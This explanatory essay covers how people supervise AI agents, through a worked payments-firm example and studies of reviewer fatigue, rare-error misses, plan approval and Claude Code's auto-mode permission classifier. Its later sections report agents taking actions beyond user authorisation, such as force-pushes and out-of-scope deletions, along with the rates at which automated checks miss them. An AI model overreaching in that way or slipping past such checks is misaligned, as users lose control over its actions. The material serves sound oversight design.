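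Where a failure happens probably explains part of this. Flattery appears in the agent's reply, where the user is already looking. Bypassing a security control, which users rated among the most serious failures, can happen several steps into a task and leave no trace in the reply. Of the 16 users asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 reported experiencing it, compared with 5 of the 17 asked about an agent bypassing security. The second figure is hard to interpret because people can report only the failures they noticed.

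These are opinions about scenarios, not measured catch rates. The relationship could also run the other way, with people rating a failure as more serious because they imagine it staying hidden. People also struggle to recall failures. When first asked to recall one without prompting, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure that fitted the definition. A firm that asks its supervisors what tends to go wrong will get a short and unrepresentative list.

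Suppose that 16 of the payments firm's 20 weekly errors cost 200 dollars each and the other four cost 1,200 dollars each. The average is still 400 dollars. If the reviewer catches 70% of the small errors and 20% of the large ones, the overall catch rate is still 60%, but the loss avoided falls from 4,800 dollars to 3,200 because most of the errors caught are small.

### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. This *low-prevalence effect* is best known from visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the share of targets missed quadrupled when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners.

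Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell targets from non-targets (*sensitivity*) from how much evidence they want before they report one (the *criterion*):

sensitivity = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

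criterion = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here *H* is the catch rate, *F* is the share of harmless items wrongly flagged, and z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. When targets were rare, the criterion rose sharply and sensitivity did not reliably change. People could still tell targets from harmless items as well as before, but they had become more reluctant to say something was wrong. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller than the published average.

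Suppose the payments reviewer catches 60% of wrong payments and queries 5% of correct ones, or 49 needless queries a week. This gives a sensitivity of 1.90 and a criterion of 0.70. After months in which nearly every payment is correct, the reviewer raises their criterion to 1.38 and queries only 1% of correct payments, or about 10 a week. Their sensitivity is unchanged, but they now catch only 33% of wrong payments. A manager who saw only the number of needless queries would think the reviewer had improved.

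A firm therefore can't assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of errors when the agent improves. If a new version made five errors a week instead of 20 and the catch rate fell from 60% to 33%, the errors that got through would still drop from eight to between three and four, because the agent's improvement would more than offset the lower catch rate.

Immediate feedback makes the shift larger. When people learn after every item whether they were right, most of the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so they come to expect nothing. Feedback that stresses misses can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which summaries that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report cancer. So a payments reviewer may learn more from a list of the errors they missed than from a screen that confirms each correct approval,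 which may teach them to expect no errors.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. If the cause is a shift in criterion, people look properly but decide too readily that no target is present. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to lapses of attention, based on tests of 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of searches. The cause matters for design because telling reviewers to be more suspicious won't help if their minds are wandering.

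The effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including having two people search together and forcing slower responses. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and this also increased false alarms. That result is one argument for planted errors.

The tendency to miss rare targets when looking for a shape in a picture may not carry over in full to comparing an invoice with a supplier file. When people sort ambiguous items without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect, and they start to count milder cases as examples of the rare category. This might happen to a reviewer asked to flag anything "suspicious", but it is less likely when the reviewer is looking for a definite mismatch.

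### Steady automation and good advice

Errors are rare partly because machines have become reliable, and reliability also affects how people divide their attention. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a flight simulation in 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between high and low every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than those whose system alternated.

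When monitoring was their only task, though, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency when people had other tasks as well, and people delegate to an agent largely so that they can do something else in the meantime.

Automation bias also lowers the share of errors a supervisor catches. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled radiologists at every level of experience, though the most experienced were misled least. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the moderately experienced group's accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% when the suggestions were wrong.

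Experience gave more protection in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers checked scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. When AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 scans as unremarkable, down from 19 of 30. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable either way. Expertise seems to help, but these results don't show that experts are immune.

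Better advice can also reduce the effort people put in. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, whose test scores he had. Some worked alone. Others received recommendations from an AI system and knew whether it was right about 75%, about 85% or almost 100% of the time. Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 85% system spent about the same time, while those with the 75% system spent about 10 seconds longer.

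This experiment is thin evidence that better AI leads to worse decisions, though people often cite it as proof. Recruiters made the right choice 72.3% of the time without AI, about 75.4% with the 75% system and about 74.4% with the 85% system. The difference between the two systems is well within chance (p = 0.52). It was borderline significant only on a second measure that also took account of recruiters' confidence. The difference in how long recruiters took was much clearer.

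Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out instead that the better system would have been right about 85% of the time if the recruiters had simply accepted its recommendations, so their changes lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. He also notes that the instructions described the two systems with different wording as well as different numbers, and doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. His point about overrides applies to any estimate of a reviewer's value, because reviewers can spoil correct work as well as catch errors, and a catch rate measures only the errors they catch.

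### What raises and lowers the catch rate

| Condition | Likely effect on the catch rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Many approval prompts in one session | Lowers it | Large experiment, but it compared different people |
| Other work at the same time | Lowers it | Flight simulation with constant reliability |
| Rare errors | Lowers it | Many experiments, mostly on visual search |
| A wrong suggestion on the screen | Lowers it, usually less for experts | Two small studies of radiology |
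| A check aimed at a particular error | Raises it | Traced case by case among 36 programmers |
| Skill at the task itself | Raises it | Consistent direction, small groups |
| A recent visible failure | May raise it for a time | Small groups, and results disagree on how long |

Nobody has measured how these conditions combine, so a designer can't start from 60% and subtract a fixed amount for each. It is more practical to start from the experiment that most resembles the supervisor's work and then consider which conditions differ. A clerk who clicks "approve" on single payments between phone calls is in much the same position as Anthropic's testers, so 5% to 20% would be a reasonable estimate. A reviewer who sits down with the invoices and the supplier file is closer to the programmers in the silent-defect study, who fixed between 28% and 51% of the defects. If that reviewer also has a definite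 list of things to compare, 60% is believable, at least while they are fresh.

A full check pays for itself at the payments firm only if the person checking catches more than 25% of errors. On these estimates, the reviewer with the supplier file would exceed that rate and the clerk between phone calls would not. The estimates are rough, so the firm should measure its own catch rate, for example by planting errors, before it relies on either one.

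## Choosing what to delegate and which decisions to keep

A clerk who approves payments between phone calls will probably miss most of the wrong ones, so having that clerk approve everything a payments agent does won't make the agent safe. The firm has to decide which actions the agent may take alone, which it may never take, and where a person's limited attention would do the most good. These decisions are easier to make before the firm switches the agent on, and a good starting point is the losses it wants to avoid.

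### Losses and control loops

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is a safety engineering method for finding how a system could cause harm even if every part works as designed. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, the agent moves a work meeting to make room, and its email to colleagues discloses the appointment. The calendar and the email tool both work correctly, and the harm comes from combining them.

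*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) begins with losses, meaning anything the people affected would find unacceptable to lose. For the payments firm, these might include money sent to the wrong party, leaked bank details, and a supplier who stops delivering because the firm pays late. The analyst then names the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. One hazard is a payment waiting to go to an account that doesn't belong to the supplier. The bank might reject it, but the firm can't count on that. Reversing the hazard gives a rule to enforce: no payment leaves until the firm has confirmed that the supplier owns the account.

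Next, the analyst draws the system as control loops, in which a controller sends commands to a process and gets feedback about it. The payments firm has one loop inside another. The clerk instructs the agent, can stop it, and reads its reports. The agent sends payments to the bank and receives confirmations. The drawing can expose a gap straight away, such as a clerk who has a stop button but no information about when to press it.

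Missing feedback can lead even skilled people to act wrongly. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals often broke, although the same pedals did not break in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator didn't reproduce this movement, so pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. Retraining the pilots or strengthening the pedals would not have fixed the cause.

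For each command, the analyst considers four ways it could go wrong. The payments firm might do this for the command that releases a payment to the bank:

| What goes wrong | Example | Feedback that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts when it shouldn't, or with the wrong details | It pays an invoice twice or uses an old account | Comparison with past payments and the supplier file |
| The agent fails to act | It skips an approved invoice | Daily list of approved invoices that are overdue |
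| The agent acts too early or too late | It pays before the goods arrive | Comparison of payment dates with delivery records |
| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | It sends half a batch, or keeps paying instalments after a contract ends | The bank's count of payments, and contract end dates |

The last row applies only to actions that have a duration, such as a batch or a series of instalments.

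Duplicate payments can be silent errors, so the firm's own software has to look for them. The clerk also has to hear about a duplicate before the money leaves. The stop button is useless if the payment goes out on Monday and the clerk learns of the duplicate from Thursday's bank statement. Holding each payment for a day would give the software time to compare records and the clerk time to stop a duplicate.

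Leveson and Thomas apply the same four questions to people. The clerk might approve a payment to the wrong account or fail to stop a batch that is paying invoices twice. If the firm expects the clerk to stop that batch, the clerk's screen has to show duplicates while the batch is running.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios that those methods found and many more. They advocate the method, though, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes its use on the most advanced AI systems as recent. STPA also deals with worst cases without estimating how often they happen, so the firm still needs error rates and costs to decide which problems are worth paying to prevent.

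Doshi and colleagues turn the results of the analysis into four kinds of rule: block an action, require it, allow it without asking, or have a person confirm it. Besides blocking payments to recently changed accounts, the payments firm could require a notice to the supplier after each payment, allow payments that match both an order and a known account, and ask a person to confirm the first payment to a new supplier. Software outside the agent has to enforce these rules by intercepting each action, because the agent may ignore an instruction.

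Doshi and colleagues tested this approach on a formal model of the calendar agent. They used a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. It found ways for private data to leak without the rules, and none with them. This guarantee covers the model, but in a real system it would also depend on the data being labeled correctly, since a rule about private data can't protect a private appointment mislabeled as public.

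### Gathering, analysing, deciding and acting

A firm can also delegate part of a task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. The payments agent gathers information by collecting invoices and analyses it by matching them with orders. It decides which invoices to pay, when and into which accounts, and it acts by sending the money.

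It may be better for the firm to automate gathering the payment details and sending the payment, and have a person make particular decisions, such as whether to accept a supplier's new bank account. A person doesn't have to do the last step just because that is when the money moves. Once a clerk has settled the payee, account and amount, retyping them into the bank's website adds errors and involves no further judgement.

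A meta-analysis of 18 experiments gives some support for keeping decisions rather than delegating them. It compared people's performance with automated systems that did more or less of the work for them. Routine performance tended to be better with more automation (the average rank correlation was 0.51, where 1 would mean that more automation always did better). When the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, performance tended to be worse the more automated the system had been (−0.34). People's awareness of the situation also tended to be lower with more automation (−0.29). Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. The harm seemed most likely when automation chose actions rather than only analysing information, although some of the experiments found none.

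Whether delegating a decision is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose that letting an agent decide which invoices to pay saves a firm 1,500 dollars a week, but adds 50,000 dollars to the cost of each outage because the clerks have forgotten how to run payments by hand. The firm gains if there is one outage every 100 weeks, because the extra cost averages 500 dollars a week, but loses if there is one every 20 weeks, because the extra cost then averages 2,500 dollars a week.

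These results apply only partly to AI agents. The −0.34 figure is for people taking over after a complete breakdown. A payments agent can break down completely, but it can also keep running and pay the wrong account, in which case nobody knows they need to take over. For such silent errors, the loss of awareness probably matters more than the loss of manual performance.

Having a person make the decision also protects against errors less than the meta-analysis might suggest. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the radiologists made every decision themselves, but wrong suggestions still misled them. An agent can do the same. If it takes a new account number from a fraudulent email and reports "bank details confirmed", the clerk still makes the decision, but using false information. The clerk needs to see the invoice and the supplier file as well as the agent's summary.

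More generally, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher, Kaber, that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that research should move from artificial tasks to the problems of real operating environments. The four functions are still a useful checklist for finding the decisions inside a task, but they are a weaker basis for predicting how well a particular clerk will supervise a particular agent.

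### Actions that are hard to take back

People say they want to approve some of an agent's actions more than others. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files and send email. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

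| Task | Stakes | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Identify the final version of an assignment | High | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students felt the least need to approve the agent's work on the assignment, although the assignment had the highest stakes. The agent only identified the file, and the student could check it before submitting anything. The email went to another person, and nobody could take it back. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent it without asking, and 18 said they had wanted a preview.

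Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*. The user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without authorisation. One student had told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have paused for a review. People who tell an agent to do a task may therefore not mean to authorise its final step. The payments firm should specify whether "pay these invoices" means preparing the payments or releasing them.

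We can't tell from the study which feature of the email mattered most, because it differed from the assignment in several ways. The students also did the tasks in the same order and used the same agent, which sent email without a preview. They rated the email the least successful of the five tasks (3.70, compared with at least 4.30 for the others), so some of their discomfort may have been about its quality.

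Users who want to approve an action may not be able to spot what is wrong with it. Anthropic's testers were able to refuse every dangerous command, but they let most of them through. An approval step before an email is sent would probably prevent much of the regret, because the user would have authorised sending it, but it might do little about mistakes in the text.

The payments firm could sort the agent's actions by whether it can undo them, whether outsiders see them, and what a mistake would cost:

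| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Do outsiders see it? | Cost of a mistake | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice with an order | Yes | No | Low | Agent |
| Put a payment in the queue | Yes, until release | No | Low while it waits | Agent |
| Ask a supplier for a missing invoice | No | Yes | Low | Agent, using wording that a person has approved |
| Release a payment to a known account | Only if the recipient returns the money | Yes | About 400 dollars | Agent, within limits and after a one-day hold |
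| Change a supplier's bank account | Yes, but not the payments that follow | Not at first | Every later payment to that supplier | Person, after phoning the supplier |

The firm can restore the old bank account number in seconds, but by then it may have sent a month of payments to a fraudster. It would miss this risk if it asked only whether it could undo the change itself. The one-day hold gives the firm a day to easily cancel an action that would later be hard to reverse, without requiring anyone to approve it.

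### Approving a plan or approving each action

When people keep a decision, they can approve a whole plan or each action as it comes up. Anthropic reported that people rejected 39% of plans and 3% of single actions, which seems to be a reason to have them approve plans.

These figures show that people respond differently to the two kinds of request, but not that they judge plans better, because nobody recorded how many of the plans or actions deserved rejection. If 60% of the plans were flawed and 1% of the actions were harmful, users would be too lenient with plans and, if anything, too strict with actions. People may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or thought of something to add, which is useful but doesn't mean they found an error. Rejection rates also differ between systems. Felder and colleagues cite one deployment in which engineers approved 82% of a coding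 agent's plans.

A better argument for reviewing plans is that they can show assumptions that single actions hide. Suppose the payments agent plans to take bank details from each invoice instead of from the supplier file. A clerk reviewing the plan could notice that assumption once. If the clerk approved payments one at a time, the same assumption would affect hundreds of requests without being visible in any of them. But if the agent later misread invoice 612, only a check on that payment would catch the error.

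Another weakness of requiring approval for every action is that people switch the requests off. Anthropic reports that 62% of its coding agent's users have at some point bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests bypassed. A firm that wants people to approve single actions should probably require approval only for a few that matter, and stop individual users from turning the requests off. Anthropic has replaced most of these requests with an automated check, but it still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

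An approved plan is also worth little if the agent doesn't follow it. Liu and colleagues, cited by Felder and colleagues, studied 16,991 runs of programming agents and found that agents often departed from their plans, and that a poor plan led to worse results than no plan. For payments, software can enforce much of the plan by refusing any payment that isn't on the approved list and requiring the clerk's approval again if the list changes. This is harder in programming, because a plan to build a feature can't list every line of code in advance.

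### Waypoint

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a code editor extension, so that people can more easily question such plans before work starts and check the work against them afterwards. The agent first studies the code without changing it, then writes a plan listing what it examined and what it could not reach. In the plan, the agent labels each important assumption as resting on evidence in the code, an outside source, a test not yet run, or only its own assertion. It also explains the main decisions and the alternatives it rejected.

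Each phase of the plan ends with conditions the work must meet. For some, the plan names a test and the expected result. Others, such as whether a page looks right, need a person's judgement, and the agent can't mark these as complete. The developer can comment on any part of the plan, edit it, reject an assumption or add a condition, then send the plan back for revision. The agent may start only when the developer accepts the plan. Developers don't have to confirm every assumption, because Felder and colleagues feared that requiring this would lead to more automatic clicking.

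A study compared Waypoint with the ordinary planning modes of two coding agents. Sixteen developers each planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with an ordinary mode. With Waypoint, they requested tests or evidence 20 times, compared with 6 in the ordinary modes, and corrected what the software should do 15 times, compared with 7. Review and revision also took longer with Waypoint, averaging 18.0 minutes instead of 8.2.

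The researchers then had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans without human help, and checked whether the finished work followed the developers' own requests. The agents followed 31 of 33 requests from the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 from the ordinary ones. This is encouraging, but the two sets contained different requests. Six of the seven requests that agents missed under the ordinary plans concerned testing, final checks or working in small steps, which Waypoint instructs agents to record. All 32 implementations passed all the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, even though one left out all the planned web and mobile changes. Another 16 implementations that agents produced without any plan also passed every test.

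The developers' confidence is a reason for caution. They were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan unattended (3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38) and reported more trust in the tool, but they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. Felder and colleagues reply that people can approve a change without understanding the whole codebase, as long as they can judge the plan's scope, assumptions and evidence. That is reasonable, but the study counted developers' requests and didn't measure what share of a plan's flaws they found. If a better-organised plan raises trust more than it helps people find flaws, it could strengthen the loop in which people trust more and check less.

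The payments firm could use the same format for its weekly run. The plan would identify the supplier file as the agent's source of bank details, and list the invoices that show a different account and any records the agent could not open. The clerk would decide how to handle the mismatched invoices before accepting the plan, and the accounting software would then block any payment not in the plan.

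## Choosing how much a person should check

With an approved plan and some blocked actions, the payments firm still has to decide how many payments the clerk should open, and which ones. The clerk's attention is limited. If the clerk's time costs 40 dollars an hour, a 2-dollar check takes three minutes, and checking all 1,000 payments would take 50 hours a week. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term *oversight saturation* for the point where agents produce work faster than people can review it and review becomes a reflex. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

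### What one check is worth

A check pays for itself when

probability of an error × catch rate × loss from the error > cost of the check

For an average payment and a fresh reviewer, a check is worth 0.02 × 0.60 × 400, or 4.80 dollars, which is more than twice its cost of 2 dollars. If the catch rate is 15%, the same check is worth 1.20 dollars and loses the firm 80 cents. At a 60% catch rate and a loss of 400 dollars, a check is worth more than it costs for any payment with more than a 0.83% chance of being wrong.

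The catch rate in this rule falls as the clerk opens more payments, because each extra check leaves less attention for the rest. Suppose that checking all 1,000 payments lowers the catch rate to 15%, so the clerk stops only three of the 20 errors. Suppose also that software scores each payment's risk from signs such as a new bank account or an unusual amount, and that the 200 riskiest payments contain 15 of the errors. A clerk who checks only those 200 and keeps a 60% catch rate stops nine errors.

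| Payments checked | Errors stopped a week | Loss avoided (dollars) | Cost of checks (dollars) | Gain (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, at a 15% catch rate | 3 | 1,200 | 2,000 | −800 |
| 200 at random, at 60% | 2.4 | 960 | 400 | 560 |
| The riskiest 200, at 60% | 9 | 3,600 | 400 | 3,200 |
| The riskiest 200 and 50 of the rest at random, at 60% | 9.2 | 3,675 | 500 | 3,175 |

Most of the gain comes from the risk score, since 200 random checks stop fewer errors than 1,000 checks by a tired reviewer. Checking the riskiest 200 gains the firm more than the 2,800 dollars it would gain from a hypothetical reviewer who checked everything without tiring. A check in the risky group is worth 18 dollars on average.

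### Why some checks should be random

The other 800 payments contain five errors, so checking one is worth 1.50 dollars and costs 2 dollars, and under the rule nobody should check them. But the firm needs to know how often those payments are wrong to apply the rule, and it can't find out if nobody checks any. The clerk would find no errors among them whether five were wrong or 50, and would come to trust that part of the agent's work without any evidence.

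The risk score can develop the same problem. If the firm updates the score using the errors the clerk finds, every unchecked payment counts as correct, and the score rates similar payments as even safer. The firm might then pay foreign suppliers, whose invoices the agent often misreads, without the clerk seeing any of the errors.

A random sample gives the firm evidence that doesn't depend on the score or on the clerk's trust. Checking 50 of the 800 costs 100 dollars a week and saves 75 on average, so the evidence costs a net 25 dollars a week. It accumulates slowly, because at the current error rate the clerk would find an error in the sample only about once every five weeks. If errors in this group rose from five a week to 20, the clerk would find about three in a month instead of fewer than one. The firm could get an earlier warning by checking a larger sample for a few weeks after any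 change to the agent or its work.

Software should choose the sample, since a clerk will tend to pick easy or interesting payments. It should also mix the sampled payments into the queue without marking them, because people who expect to find nothing are more likely to miss an error.

The firm has to count the two groups separately. Dividing the 9.2 errors found by the 250 payments checked gives an error rate of 3.7%, nearly twice the true rate, because most of the checks were on risky payments. The weekly sample covers one in 16 of the 800 payments in its group, so the 0.19 errors it finds on average represent about three among the 800. Adding the nine found in the risky group gives 12, and dividing by the 60% catch rate gives the true total of 20.

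### A model of a reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled how much of a coding agent's work should go to a person. Software gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest wait for a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, *r*, is their chance of stopping a dangerous action, and it depends on how many actions they have reviewed so far, ℓ:

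*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before their reliability starts to fall. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops every dangerous action up to the 25th review. The share they stop then falls by two percentage points with each review, reaching 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions, mostly chosen because they were hard to judge. Of these, 83 were dangerous, meaning that they needed a person's approval or should not have run at all. If the reviewer never tired, the safest policy would be to send them everything. With a reviewer who tires, the safest policy sends less:

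| Capacity (reviews) | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety therefore rises and then falls as the reviewer sees more actions. This result follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than fitted to data from people. The curve also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The percentages in the table reflect a difficult set of actions and a risk score that performed poorly on it, so they don't predict results in ordinary work.

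The order of the reviews matters too. In this model, an extra review does harm only when it comes before a dangerous action and uses up attention that the reviewer needed for it. A reviewer who saw the riskiest actions first could continue down the list without missing any more of them, and would lose only time. A coding agent asks for approval as it works, so its user can't choose the order. The payments firm holds payments for a day and can sort them. (A clerk facing a queue of 1,000 may still hurry from the start, which the model ignores.)

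Turan intends the model for subjective judgements whose consequences appear late. Three simulated reviewers, played by AI models with different attitudes to risk, agreed only moderately about the 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of them safe, and the cautious one 45. When the correct answer eventually becomes known, Turan recommends measuring the person and the software against it and using whichever does better. This applies to many payment errors, since whether a payment is a duplicate doesn't depend on the clerk's attitude to risk.

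### Whether checking less is a mistake

If checking everything can be worse than checking some things, a supervisor who checks less may be doing the right thing. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used this point in 2000 to criticise research on complacency. People with several tasks have to look away from each one some of the time, and even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss a failure that happens between looks. So a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, researchers would have to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often. Moray and Inagaki also objected, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be the fault of a badly designed system.

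Complacency researchers reply that the concept describes a real pattern in how people divide their attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the field, concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In a 1993 flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants whose automation had constant reliability missed more of its failures than participants with the same workload whose automation varied in reliability, so workload alone can't explain the difference. But a sensible person might also check a machine more often when its reliability keeps changing, so the comparison doesn't show whether anyone checked too little.

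*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* supplies the standard that Moray and Inagaki asked for. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation and finds the one with the lowest penalty. By this measure, people in earlier experiments who had constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently. This supports the complacency researchers, but those people's monitoring became more efficient with time, whereas complacency should have made it worse as their trust grew. So they do seem to have monitored badly, but growing trust is a doubtful explanation.

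In the model, the best pattern of monitoring was also the same however reliable the automation was. That result may hold only in this simulation, because its rule for valuing checks makes each check worth less as errors become rarer.

Together, the rule and the random sample give the payments firm a standard for how much a clerk should check. A clerk who skips the 200 risky payments is under-supervising, but one who leaves a low-risk payment unopened because it isn't in the sample is following the standard. The firm has to set this standard itself because skipping a check saves the clerk three minutes, while the firm bears the 400-dollar loss.

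People can also misjudge the risk of a rare but severe loss. Aerossurance describes a near miss in 2015, when British track workers walked back along a railway line near Doncaster while trains were running. They had done the same earlier that day without incident, so they assumed it would be safe after lunch. But one uneventful walk is almost no evidence about the risk of a fatal accident that might happen once in thousands of walks.

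### Automated checks in Claude Code

Software can do some of the checking before a person sees anything. The March 2026 version of auto mode, an automated check in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, sorts actions into three tiers, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Auto mode has since replaced most of the agent's approval prompts.

In auto mode, first-tier actions go ahead because they change nothing, as reading a file does, or because the user has specifically allowed them. Second-tier actions are edits to files inside the project, which also go ahead because developers can review and undo them later. Everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services, goes to a second AI model, which checks whether the user authorised the action. Auto mode also suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any shell command, because they would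 let the most dangerous commands skip this check.

The second model works in two stages. A fast filter answers only yes or no, under instructions to block an action if in doubt. If it blocks the action, a slower review reasons through the case and may release it. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised:

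| Check | Ordinary actions blocked (false alarms) | Overreaching actions allowed (misses) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast filter, then slower review | 0.4% | 17% |

Out of 10,000 ordinary actions, the filter would block 850, and the slower review would then release all but 40 of those. But the review also releases some dangerous actions that the filter blocked, and it doesn't check the actions that the filter allowed, so adding it can only increase the number of dangerous actions that get through. Anthropic accepted this increase in return for far fewer interruptions.

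The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. People can make the same mistake with a payments agent, for example by treating an instruction to "sort out this supplier" as permission to change the supplier's bank account.

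The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its decision. When Anthropic added the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the model became worse at judging the overreaching actions. Withholding explanations, at least at first, would also suit human reviewers. For example, the payments firm could have the clerk compare the invoice with the supplier file before reading the agent's summary.

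### Later versions and an outside test

Anthropic has changed the check several times since March. By August 2026, the check was no longer supposed to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asked. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the software now shows the second model what the command would affect. Apollo Research, an outside firm, tested the check with artificial attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the check, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately malicious actions, so these rates aren't comparable with the 17%.

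Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, describes a stricter approach to consent. To lift a block, a user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" isn't enough without the branch name. A newer model now does the checking by default, and auto mode is the standard setting for interactive sessions on every plan.

An outside test of a recent version shows how much such a check depends on what the user has written down. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave 128 software operations tasks to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The requests were deliberately ambiguous. One asked the agent to delete old experiment files in a certain range, but did not say that it could delete only the user's own files. The automated checks allowed between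 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope.

In 132 of the 143 overreaching actions, the broken rule appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated its scope, and had the checks judge the same actions again:

| Coding agent | Overreaching actions allowed, original request | Overreaching actions allowed, scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, scope stated |
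|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Adding one sentence that stated the scope reduced both kinds of error, which changing the strictness of a check usually can't do. Using stronger AI models did not reliably help. The added sentence also helped the agents. When they repeated the tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an overreaching action in 384 runs.

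These results are probably a best case for stating the scope, because Yang and colleagues took the sentences stating it from the answer key. A real user may leave out the rule that turns out to matter. The checks were also inconsistent. On three occasions, Claude Code's check allowed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 overreaching actions. A check can also approve an action despite rating it as poorly authorised. In one run, Codex's check rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because the harm seemed small or reversible.

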